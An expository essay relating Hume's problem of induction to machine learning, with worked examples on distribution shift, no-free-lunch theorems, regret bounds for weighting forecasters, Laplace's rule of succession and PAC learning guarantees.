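# Whether past pairings in training data justify expectations in new conditions

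## Repeated pairings and the step to new cases

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A baker whose dough has risen every time she added yeast expects the next batch to rise too. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which engineers build programs from examples instead of writing out the rules, works in the same way on a far larger scale, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it automated induction. It produces a model, which is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, and returns a prediction, such as "cat" or the next word. Engineers train the model on a great many pairings of inputs with outputs, and people then use it on inputs that were not among them.

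What makes it reasonable to expect a past pairing to hold in the next case, especially under different conditions? The success of machine learning so far does not settle this, because that success is itself a record of past cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* acknowledges that this success has not removed the philosophical problem.

### What training does

A model contains parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what it predicts for a given input. Training sets these numbers. Engineers start with more or less arbitrary values and collect examples, each pairing an input with the outcome that accompanied it. A program runs the model on an input and computes the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the recorded outcome. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this with more examples. After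 enough rounds, the predictions match the recorded pairings about as well as the training procedure and the model's structure allow.

For many models, language models among them, the prediction is a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The effect of this choice is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that B followed A in 980 of 1,000 examples, and that the model has to give one probability, q, for B whenever the input is A. The total loss is

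−980 log q − 20 log(1 − q)

and it is smallest where 980/q = 20/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.98. So training pushes the output towards the frequency in the data. That frequency is in turn an estimate of how probable B is given A under the training distribution, where a distribution means the probabilities with which the different possible cases turn up. To say that a model "expects" B after A means no more than that it gives B a high number. In practice the match is looser, because one set of parameters serves all inputs, and the number for A also depends on examples that merely resemble A.

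### A thousand parcels

Staff at a hypothetical courier firm log 1,000 parcels marked "out for delivery" in the morning (A) and note which of them arrive the same day (B).

| Destination | Arrived the same day | Arrived later | Total | Share the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 891 | 9 | 900 | 99% |
| Country | 89 | 11 | 100 | 89% |
| All parcels | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 98% |

B followed A in 98% of the logged cases, and more reliably in town than in the country. A rule that always predicts same-day arrival has a training error of 2%, meaning that it gets 2% of the training examples wrong.

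The log includes only parcels marked "out for delivery", so nobody can tell from it whether they are more likely to arrive the same day than other parcels. Perhaps 98% of all parcels do. The log also doesn't show whether the status causes the arrival. If a clerk typed "out for delivery" against a parcel that was still in the warehouse, the parcel would presumably stay there. Finally, the 98% figure describes a thousand past deliveries and doesn't cover parcel 1,001.

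People still apply the past proportion to new cases. In *Of the probability of causes*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume supposes he has found that nineteen ships out of twenty return. When he sees twenty leave port, he pictures nineteen coming home and one lost. His later essay *Of Probability* (1748) makes the general claim that the mind transfers past outcomes to the future in the proportion in which they appeared. A model that outputs 0.98 for the next parcel makes the same transfer by arithmetic.

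### Expectations about the world and about the model

When people rely on a model, two expectations are easily confused. One is the model's prediction about the world, such as that a parcel will arrive today. The other is the users' expectation that the model will keep predicting well. Users normally base theirs on a separate record, the model's test results. An engineer whose model classified 980 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and who expects it to get the next one right, is making an induction of her own. Her table has the same form as the courier's, with "photograph of this sort" as A and "correct answer" as B.

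Each expectation can fail in its own way. Suppose the depot staff start setting the status the evening before the van leaves. The model behaves as before and outputs 0.98, but the prediction is wrong because the depot's practice has changed.

For the reverse case, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) that has learned to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The top-left pixel happened to be red in every training photograph, but in a new photograph it is yellow. Nothing relevant to identifying the animal has changed. But two rules fit the training data equally well, and a network can represent them almost equally easily. One rule is to answer according to the animal. The other is to do so only if the pixel is red, and to swap the answers if it is not. Aaronson and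 colleagues concede that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail like this. They argue, however, that the classic theorems about learning cannot explain why it doesn't, because those theorems assume that training cases and test cases come from the same distribution. They regard the example as a modern version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle, which is also about rules that agree on all the evidence so far. Real systems are more likely to fail by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in training but is not reliably tied to it elsewhere.

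Engineers have an advantage over observers of nature because they can test the model on inputs they choose before anything depends on it. Testing a few edited photographs would show that the model relies on the pixel, but only if someone thought to check for that.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers of these systems define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and make safety claims only for that range. No one can assume that the guarantees hold outside it. Hodge and colleagues add that in a complex environment it is hard to know when a system has left this range.

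### How conditions can be new

The usual starting point is the assumption that all cases, seen and unseen, are independent draws from one distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). Cases from the training distribution are in-distribution, and cases from a different one are out-of-distribution. The assumption can break when the distribution changes in how often each input x occurs, P(x), or in how probable each outcome y is for a given input, P(y|x).

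In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates), P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose that before Christmas the share of parcels going to country addresses rises from a tenth to half. Town parcels still arrive the same day 99% of the time and country parcels 89% of the time, but the overall share drops to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 89% = 94%. A model that has learned the two rates separately needs no correction, but one that receives only the status still outputs 0.98 and is now overconfident.

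Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) itself. It occurs, for example, when the depot starts setting the status the evening before. The message and addresses stay the same, but the parcel comes a day later, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

A case may also lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of cases that have any chance of occurring under it. Suppose the firm takes on an island where it has never delivered. The log holds no island parcels, so the share that arrived the same day is 0 divided by 0. Chen and Xia (2026) describe the general problem in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The training distribution fixes a conditional probability only for inputs within its support. Outside the support, any value is compatible with it, and more data from the same source will not help because none of it will fall there. The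 size of the concept shift on the island is also undefined, because there is no earlier relation to compare the new one with. Chen and Xia criticize the older definitions for this. The model still returns a number for an island address, but that number comes from parameters fitted to other places.

Writers do not use these labels uniformly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, applies "concept shift" to the appearance of new classes after training, such as an animal that is neither cat nor dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts inputs from regions outside the training data as covariate shift. This looser use of "covariate shift" can mislead. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the term with a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. If the training set contained some night images and night becomes more common, the definition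 fits. If it contained none, night images lie outside the support, and the training images provide no evidence about whether the relation "stays the same" there. Engineers believe it does on other grounds, such as that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the dark. Hodge and colleagues' example of a traffic sign detector is clearer, because a Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car developed for the European market.

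The classification also depends on what the model receives as input. One cause of covariate shift that Hodge and colleagues list is a software fault in which one component uses Celsius and another uses Fahrenheit. But if the model receives only the number, a reading of 30 may now go with a hot day when it used to go with frost, which looks like concept shift. Likewise, the Christmas parcels are a case of covariate shift if the inputs include addresses, but if the model receives only the status, the drop from 98% to 94% is a change in P(y|x).

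### Hume's argument

All of this assumes that it is reasonable to expect a past pairing to continue, even when nothing seems to have changed. Hume asked what justifies that expectation. He published his argument in the *Treatise* in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748, in the book later titled *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*.

Hume starts from the point that we can learn very little by inspecting a thing on its own. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the relevant part of the *Enquiry*, he remarks that Adam could not have told from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. We have to learn the connection from experience, which supplies constant conjunction. *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, the corresponding section of the *Treatise*, uses the example of flame and heat. People remember that flames have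 always come with heat, so when they see a new flame, they infer heat.

Hume distinguishes "such objects have always had such effects" from "similar objects will have similar effects" and asks what leads from the first statement to the second. He says any reasoning between them must rely on the premise that cases outside our experience resemble those within it, and that the course of nature remains uniform. Philosophers now call this the Uniformity Principle. He recognizes two kinds of argument that might establish it.

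Logic alone cannot prove that past pairings will hold in new cases. A logical proof shows that denying its conclusion is a contradiction, and a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire.

The remaining option is to justify the principle that nature is uniform from experience, by arguing that nature will be uniform in future because it has been uniform so far. This argument is circular, because any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones already relies on that principle.

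A natural objection is that experience teaches more than bare conjunction. From many nourishing loaves people learn that bread has some hidden power to nourish, and the power explains why the next loaf will nourish as well. Hume is willing to grant the power. What past experience shows, he replies, is that those loaves had it at that time. That another loaf of the same colour and texture has it is one more step from the observed to the unobserved, since the hidden nature of a thing may change without any change in how it looks. (The depot's evening habit is a change of just this sort.)

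Repetition doesn't justify the step to new cases either. A hundred instances that are exactly alike give reason nothing to work with beyond what the first provided, yet people hesitate after one and feel sure after a hundred. Hume infers that something other than argument produces this confidence. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next part of the *Enquiry*, he calls it custom, or habit. After two things have constantly occurred together, the appearance of one leads the mind to expect the other. Training fits that description rather well, since each example shifts the parameters a little and the procedure never tests whether future cases will resemble past ones. The parallel has limits, because Hume was explaining human belief, and the engineers who choose a training method may have arguments of their own for it.

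Hume was less radical than he can seem. He wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and he did not advise anyone to stop learning from it. He thought the inference was as unavoidable as feeling love towards someone who does us good, and that nature had been wise to leave such a necessary operation to instinct, because reason is slow and prone to error. Nor did he predict that the future will be different, which is also a claim about unobserved cases and would be just as hard to justify.

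Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hume's argument is. The dispute concerns the final premise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, in *The Problem of Induction*, that if no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the next one, the inference is not justified. Most readers through history have taken Hume for a sceptic about induction, but Don Garrett and David Owen deny that he relied on this premise and read him as making a claim about how the mind works. On either reading, the chain of reasoning is missing, which is already a problem for anyone judging what a trained model's record is worth. The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory raise a similar problem, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites them to explain why nobody can guarantee low error on new cases without making assumptions.

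Hume's argument does not apply to an expectation that states its premise. "If next month's parcels come from the same distribution as the thousand in the log, then most probably about 98% of them will arrive the same day" can be true whether or not nature is uniform. A warrant is a reason like this one, which supports an expectation given stated assumptions and so makes it more than a habit. This warrant assumes far less than the Uniformity Principle, and a dispatcher can investigate its assumption by asking the depot whether anyone has changed how they set the status. That check also relies on past experience, since she will believe the answer because the depot has been truthful before.

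## Why data alone cannot justify a prediction

Hume observed that a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, so logic alone cannot rule one out. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, that give this observation a mathematical form. If one averages evenly over everything that could happen next, any procedure that predicts from past data has the same error rate as guessing.

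Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This sounds absurd for methods that engineers use every day, such as cross-validation, in which they hold back part of their data, test several candidate models on it and keep the one with the fewest errors. According to Wolpert, this is no more justified than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the model with the most errors.

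### Three mornings of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the result with an example. Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and, before trying it, predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The only evidence is how it tasted on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learning algorithm in this setting specifies a guess for every possible record of earlier mornings. It needs one guess for the first morning, two for the second, and four for the third. Each of these seven guesses is either T or N, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

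The table compares two of them. Both guess T on the first morning. After that, "Repeat" guesses that the oatmeal will taste as it did the day before, and "Reverse" guesses the opposite.

| History | Errors made by Repeat | Errors made by Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Repeat does better in TTT and NNN, and Reverse does better in TNT and NTN. Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same is true of all 128 algorithms. Each algorithm's error rate therefore averages 1/2 over the eight histories.

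For any algorithm, exactly one history produces each pattern of hits and misses. Suppose the pattern is hit, miss, hit. The algorithm's first guess is fixed, so a hit on the first morning determines how the oatmeal tasted. That taste determines the second guess, and the miss then determines how the second bowl tasted. The third bowl is determined in the same way. The eight patterns therefore match the eight histories one to one. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

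### The counting argument

Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland give a general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a rule assigns one of k outcomes to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outcomes for m of them. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could still have any of the k outcomes, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data. Fixing the outcome of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules give that outcome, whichever outcome it is. Therefore, whatever outcome the learner predicts for an unseen input, only one in k of the rules that fit the data gives that outcome.

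Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outcomes, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11, and must predict what goes with 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers follows from about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would answer 0, using the rule "the outcome equals the input". The rule "take the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19" also fits the observations, and it gives 9.

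More data would reduce the number of rules that fit, but the remaining rules would still be split evenly among the possible answers for an unseen input. A learner who has seen 18 of the 19 inputs still has 19 rules left, one for each possible outcome of the last input. The same argument applies to the expectation that a model will keep performing well. If an engineer tests a model on some inputs and records "right" or "wrong" for each, half of the ways to complete her table have "wrong" in the next row.

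All this concerns inputs that the learner has not seen. Most of learning theory instead measures a rule's risk, its expected error, over all inputs, including any in the training data. Wolpert excluded the training inputs because, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the ability to reproduce a training set is typically of no interest, and counting it can make results misleading. Excluding them usually makes little difference to the theorems. For example, Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million training examples. The two measures then differ, on average, by less than about one in a million.

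### Learning from earlier problems

So far the theorems match only the first half of Hume's dilemma, since they show what mathematics cannot prove. But people usually defend a learning method at least partly by saying that it has worked before. Every method has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it select one rule over another that fits the data equally well, and engineers keep the biases that worked well on earlier problems.

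Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to this defence. If each of the kⁿ possible rules is numbered, a series of learning problems is itself a rule, which assigns to each position in the series the number of the rule that was correct there. Even if the learner knows the complete correct rule for every problem so far, the possible continuations of the series split evenly over all kⁿ rules for the next problem, by the same count as before. With three inputs and yes-or-no outcomes, there are eight rules. If "always yes" was correct in each of the first hundred problems, each of the eight rules is still correct for the next problem in equally many continuations.

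Evolution cannot by itself explain why inborn biases would work in new conditions. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with an inborn rule that turns numbers from 0 to 18 into numbers from 0 to 18. Every day an input arrives, and only the creatures whose rule returns that same number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every rule equally often and day four brings a new number, one in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive it, the same as chance. Survival is better than chance only if rules like "return the input" were already more common in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues think real organisms did start with such a bias, because molecules easily arrange themselves into simple computing machines. In that case the bias came before any selection and needs a different justification.

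This is the circle Hume described, in a form that can be counted. A method's record can still support a bias for the next problem if some premise links that problem to the earlier ones. The theorem shows only that the premise cannot come from the record itself. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the related point that one can treat the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, but cannot then use that simplicity to explain the success.

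### What an even average assumes

The weak point in Wolpert's conclusion is the step from counting to probability. One in 19 rules pairs 0 with 0, but the probability of that pairing is one in 19 only if all the rules are equally probable, which is a strong assumption. If all eight oatmeal histories are equally probable, then the taste each morning is like the toss of a fair coin, which no algorithm can learn to predict.

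Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this criticism through several authors. George Boole noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, then drawing balls and putting them back gives no information about the next draw. Rao and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the even average describes a random universe in which learning is impossible. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz considers infinite sequences of two outcomes, where the even weighting makes it certain that both outcomes occur equally often in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence. A person who adopts this weighting is therefore sure that the world has no patterns, rather than undecided about whether it does.

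Wolpert anticipated the objection. He replied that critics can weight situations to favour any algorithm they like, and that as many weightings favour method A over method B as the reverse. He saw the even weighting as the average case, and thought that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the true weighting favours it, though he never denied that some algorithms work better than others in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting weightings equally makes the same assumption one level up. They add that since Wolpert claims that all algorithms are equivalent, he has to justify the average on which the claim rests. This seems right, and it refutes the idea that cross-validation is no better than its opposite.

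A weaker statement still holds without assigning probabilities to possible worlds. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, an algorithm that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error above 1/4 in some situation where another algorithm makes no errors.

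The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar construction in 1963 to argue that Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formal method of induction was futile, as Tom Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). For any prediction method that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always adding the outcome to which the method assigns the lower probability. The method fails at every step, but a computer can generate the sequence, so a different method predicts it perfectly. The argument requires only that nature could behave like this, as with Hume's snow that burns like fire.

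### Justification relative to a set of rules

If no algorithm can succeed everywhere on data alone, one response is to stop treating data as the only input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take a second input, which they call a model, meaning a set of candidate rules (a hypothesis class) rather than a trained program. In empirical risk minimisation, the most common example, the learner picks the rule in the hypothesis class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The method is incomplete until someone supplies the class. In the courier example from the previous section, the firm might supply four rules, one for each way of assigning "today" or "later" to town and country parcels.

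Relative to such a class, one can prove that the algorithm does well. Suppose the class contains |F| rules and the learner has n examples, all independent draws from one distribution. Then the expected error of the rule it picks exceeds the error of the best rule in the class by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points. The opposite algorithm picks the rule with the most training errors, and by the same mathematics its expected error is within 1.9 points of that of the worst rule in the class. This gives a reason to prefer minimising training errors to maximising them, and the reason holds for any class of that size.

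This is compatible with the two algorithms being equally good on Wolpert's average. In a world of coin tosses, every rule has an error of about 1/2, so the best and worst rules in the class hardly differ, and it hardly matters which of them an algorithm approaches.

The guarantee leaves the choice of class to the user. If no rule in the class predicts well, the algorithm will reliably find the best of those poor rules. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds only if the class is restrictive, so the user cannot solve this problem by including every conceivable rule. Even before anyone chooses a class, a learner who prefers rules with few past errors assumes that past errors are a guide to future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the i.i.d. assumption makes this preference provably good, but they acknowledge that one cannot relax that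 assumption very far. Their answer therefore helps least when conditions have changed, which is when people most need it.

It also fits large neural networks poorly. These networks can represent almost any rule, so the hypothesis class restricts very little. The bias comes largely from the training procedure, which favours some of the many rules that fit over others. Sterkenburg (2023) concedes in the lecture slides *Epistemology and theory of machine learning* that classical theory has trouble explaining how such systems perform on new cases. A user can at least inspect and debate the assumption when it is stated as a hypothesis class, but with a neural network it is often unclear what the assumption is.

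### Local facts

A user who has written down a hypothesis class still needs a reason to think that it contains a good rule. The philosophers of science John Norton and Samir Okasha would tell her to look for that reason in the subject matter. According to Norton's material theory of induction, an inductive inference is supported by some fact about the things in question, not by a universal rule of inference. In one of his examples, a chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth may expect all bismuth to melt at the same temperature, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share a melting point. The same inference about wax would be bad, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Since the two inferences have the same form, the form cannot be what makes the first one good.

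Elliott Sober supports this view by pointing out a fallacy in Hume's argument. Hume moved from "every induction needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every induction needs", which is like inferring from "everyone has a mother" that someone is everyone's mother. Without a single principle behind all inductions, the charge of circularity no longer holds. The courier's dispatcher, for example, needs to assume only that the depot staff still set the status in the same way.

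But her grounds for that assumption are past experience too. Sober himself emphasises that local assumptions also need justification, so an endless regress may have replaced the circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is far from clear that Norton's theory escapes this regress. Okasha finds the regress less worrying than the circle, because it never requires anyone to accept one enormous, untestable assumption.

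The regress brings us no closer to the final justification Hume demanded, but it makes a practical difference because people can check a local assumption and may find that it is false. In his lectures, Sterkenburg describes two projects in the theory of knowledge. One, "defensive" epistemology, is to trace each belief back to its ultimate basis, and many philosophers of science now regard it as a dead end. The other, which is "forwards-looking", is to start from beliefs that nobody seriously doubts and ask how best to improve on them. Mathematical guarantees relative to a hypothesis class serve the second project well.

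The local view is harder to apply to general-purpose systems. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that as problems become more general, the assumptions become more complex and harder to defend in advance. A courier firm can list the facts its predictions depend on, but nobody can write down the local facts behind everything people might ask of a chatbot. Marc Lange has raised a similar difficulty from the history of science, citing cases where researchers made inductions while knowing very little about the subject.

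### Weighting forecasters by their record

Schurz takes another approach, which he calls meta-induction. He argues that a person who tracks the success of the available prediction methods, and weights them accordingly, will in the long run do about as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. He does not try to show that induction itself will succeed. According to *Solomonoff induction*, the core of the approach consists of theorems from "prediction with expert advice", a branch of computer science.

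*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes a prediction game against an adversary. In each round, several forecasters announce their predictions, the learner combines them into its own, and the adversary then chooses the outcome. The learner's regret with respect to a forecaster is its total loss minus the forecaster's. The game requires no assumption about the distribution of outcomes, so they may follow a pattern for years and then stop following it.

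A learner that copies whichever forecaster has done best so far can make many more errors than the best forecaster. Rathmanner and Hutter call this strategy "follow the leader" in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain, another always predicts dry weather, and every day an adversary makes the weather the opposite of what the current leader predicts. After 1,000 days the learner has been wrong 1,000 times. The two forecasters have made 1,000 errors between them, so the better one has made at most 500.

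A learner can avoid this by choosing a forecaster at random each round, with probabilities that depend on past losses, as *SafePredict* (2017) explains. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1. When a forecaster makes an error, the learner multiplies that forecaster's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. The chance of following a forecaster is its share of the total weight. The adversary may know the weights but must choose the outcome without knowing which forecaster was drawn. If the forecasts are numbers and the loss is convex (the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses), the learner can output the weighted average of the forecasts instead of drawing one, which is the setup in *MetaCURL* (2024).

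The bound on regret follows from watching the total weight W of N forecasters over T rounds.

1. W starts at N. It can never fall below the weight of the best forecaster alone, which after L* errors is e^(−ηL*).
2. When the learner is likely to be wrong, much of the weight lies on forecasters that are about to lose some of it. If ℓ is the learner's probability of error in a round, W shrinks in that round to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. (This is an inequality proved by Wassily Hoeffding.)
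3. Let L be the sum of these probabilities, which is the learner's expected number of errors. Over T rounds, e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and it then equals

√(T ln N / 2)

For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so each error reduces a forecaster's weight by about 13%. The bound is √(1,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 34. If the best of the ten makes 100 errors, the learner's expected total is at most 134. Over 100,000 rounds the bound rises to 339, but the excess per round drops from 3.4% to 0.34%. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, show that the learner can consult only M of the N forecasters in each round and still have regret of the order of √((N/M) · T ln N).

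The result is stronger if the forecasters state probabilities and the penalty is the logarithmic loss from the previous section. The learner can give each of the N forecasters an initial weight of 1/N and mix their probabilities. The mixture then assigns the actual sequence of outcomes at least 1/N of the probability that any one forecaster assigned to it. Taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most ln N for any number of rounds, or about 2.3 for ten forecasters. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that this doesn't carry over to plain yes-or-no predictions. Putnam's adversary can make every prediction wrong if the learner commits to 0 or 1 without randomness.

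Schurz's second step draws on past experience. Methods that extrapolate past regularities have so far predicted better than rivals such as fortune-telling or guesswork, so a learner that weights methods by their record will now rely on them. Schurz holds that the argument is not circular, because the reason for trusting the record is the theorem, which does not depend on experience.

### What low regret leaves open

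The argument gives a reason to weight methods by their record, but not to expect the next prediction to be right, because the bound only compares the learner with the forecasters in the pool. If the best of the ten is wrong in 480 rounds out of 1,000, the bound allows the learner 514 errors, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ebtekar and colleagues do not see rivals outside the pool as a problem when nobody could have used them, such as a program that happens to contain next year's results. They accept that even an ideal learner of this kind may predict badly, and claim only that no method available to us would do much better.

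Regret is also a total over many rounds, so it can stay low while the learner fails for a long stretch. Suppose forecaster A makes 25 errors in the first 500 rounds and 250 in the last 500, B makes 250 and then 25, and the other eight are wrong half the time throughout. By the halfway point B has made 225 more errors than A, so the learner puts nearly all its weight on A. B doesn't catch up until the end, so for almost all of the last 500 rounds the learner follows A and is wrong about half the time, while B is right 95% of the time. The bound still holds, because A and B both finish with 275 errors and the learner finishes with about as many.

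Finally, the learner has to find out after each round which predictions were right. A language model whose parameters are fixed after training does not reweight anything when its answers turn out to be wrong. Its users can track its accuracy and switch to another model, but only in tasks where somebody eventually learns the correct answer.

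## What is guaranteed when new cases come from the same source

If all cases are independent draws from one distribution (the i.i.d. assumption), one can use a rule's past record to calculate a limit on how often it is likely to fail in future. The regret bounds for weighted forecasters, by contrast, provide little information about how often the next predictions will be right.

### One pairing without exception

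Suppose the courier firm opens a second depot, and all of its first 1,000 parcels marked "out for delivery" arrive the same day. The observed frequency is 100%, but it still isn't certain that the next parcel will arrive the same day.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered a question of this form about the sunrise. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, recount his figures. He placed the dawn of history 5,000 years back, counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, θ, and began by giving equal weight to every value of θ between 0 and 1. After n successes in n trials, the probability of another success is

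∫θⁿ⁺¹dθ / ∫θⁿdθ = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. For the new depot it gives 1,001/1,002, or a chance of about 0.1% that the next parcel is late. With x successes in n trials the formula becomes (x + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 97.9% for the first depot's 980 out of 1,000.

Laplace gave equal weight to every success rate, while Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every history. For three mornings of oatmeal, Wolpert's average gives each of the eight histories a weight of 1/8. Laplace's weights are 1/4 each for TTT (all tasty) and NNN (none tasty), and 1/12 for each of the other six. After two tasty mornings, another tasty one is therefore three times as probable as a bad one under Laplace's weights. Learning is possible here because the weights favoured steady histories from the start.

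The starting weights also affect the answer. Harold Jeffreys proposed weights that favour rates near 0 and 1, which give (n + ½)/(n + 1). The chance of a late parcel is then 0.05%, half of Laplace's figure. Martin and colleagues find this troubling, since both sets of weights are supposed to express ignorance.

A cruder calculation needs no starting weights. If the true rate of late arrival is p, the probability that 1,000 parcels in a row arrive on time is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is at most e^(−1000p). For any p above 0.3%, this is less than e^(−3), or about 5%. So either the rate is at most 0.3%, or the depot has had a run of luck with a probability below 5%. In general, after n cases without exception, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 95% describes the method, which gives too low a limit at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is.) An engineer whose model classifies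 1,000 test photographs without an error can claim the same 0.3% limit. She would need three million flawless cases to lower it to one in a million.

Both calculations hold only if the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. They also use only the count. Laplace said that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons.

### When order does not matter

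Laplace's weights for TTN, TNT and NTT are all 1/12, so only the number of tasty mornings matters, not their order. Cases are exchangeable if every order is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent, because each ace dealt leaves fewer aces for later.

Bruno de Finetti proved that if an exchangeable sequence of successes and failures could go on forever, it has the same probabilities as independent trials with one unknown success rate. So a dispatcher who judges that the order of her parcels carries no information is committed to reasoning as Laplace did, though perhaps with different starting weights.

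Exchangeability is enough for a simple guarantee about the next case. Consider 1,001 parcels. The last one can be the only late one only if exactly one of the 1,001 is late, and that parcel is equally likely to be in any position. Before the first parcel leaves, the probability that 1,000 arrive on time and the next one doesn't is therefore at most 1/1,001. (Conformal prediction, a method of stating uncertainty, builds on this kind of argument.)

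The assumption fails when something changes over time. If the 20 late parcels in the first depot's log were the last 20 entries, nobody should expect a 98% on-time rate tomorrow. The dispatcher can look for such patterns in the log, but the assumption also covers tomorrow's parcels, which the log doesn't include.

### Rules chosen to fit the data

The 3/n bound applies to a rule chosen before looking at the cases, but training chooses a rule because it fits them. In a class of 2²⁰ rules (about a million) that are each wrong in 5% of cases, any one rule has a 0.6% chance of getting 100 examples right by luck, so on average about 6,200 rules will get all 100 right. A learner who picks one of these and applies the 3/n bound will conclude that its error is at most 3%, when it is actually 5%.

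In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a theory that corrects for this selection. Its guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because they allow a small probability δ that the sample was misleading and a small error rate ε even when it was not. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the short proof for a finite hypothesis class H.

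1. Call a rule bad if its risk is above ε. The probability that a particular bad rule fits all m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. Setting this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 2²⁰ rules and δ = ε = 0.01, this is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,850 examples. After that many examples, the learner can be 99% confident that any rule in the class with no training errors is right in at least 99% of cases. With a single rule and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3, and the formula reduces to the 3/n bound.

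The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. A class a million times larger, with 2⁴⁰ rules, needs about 3,230 examples. Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed. As Aaronson notes, no finite sample is enough if ε or δ must be zero. A sample can always miss rare cases, and some unlucky samples are always possible.

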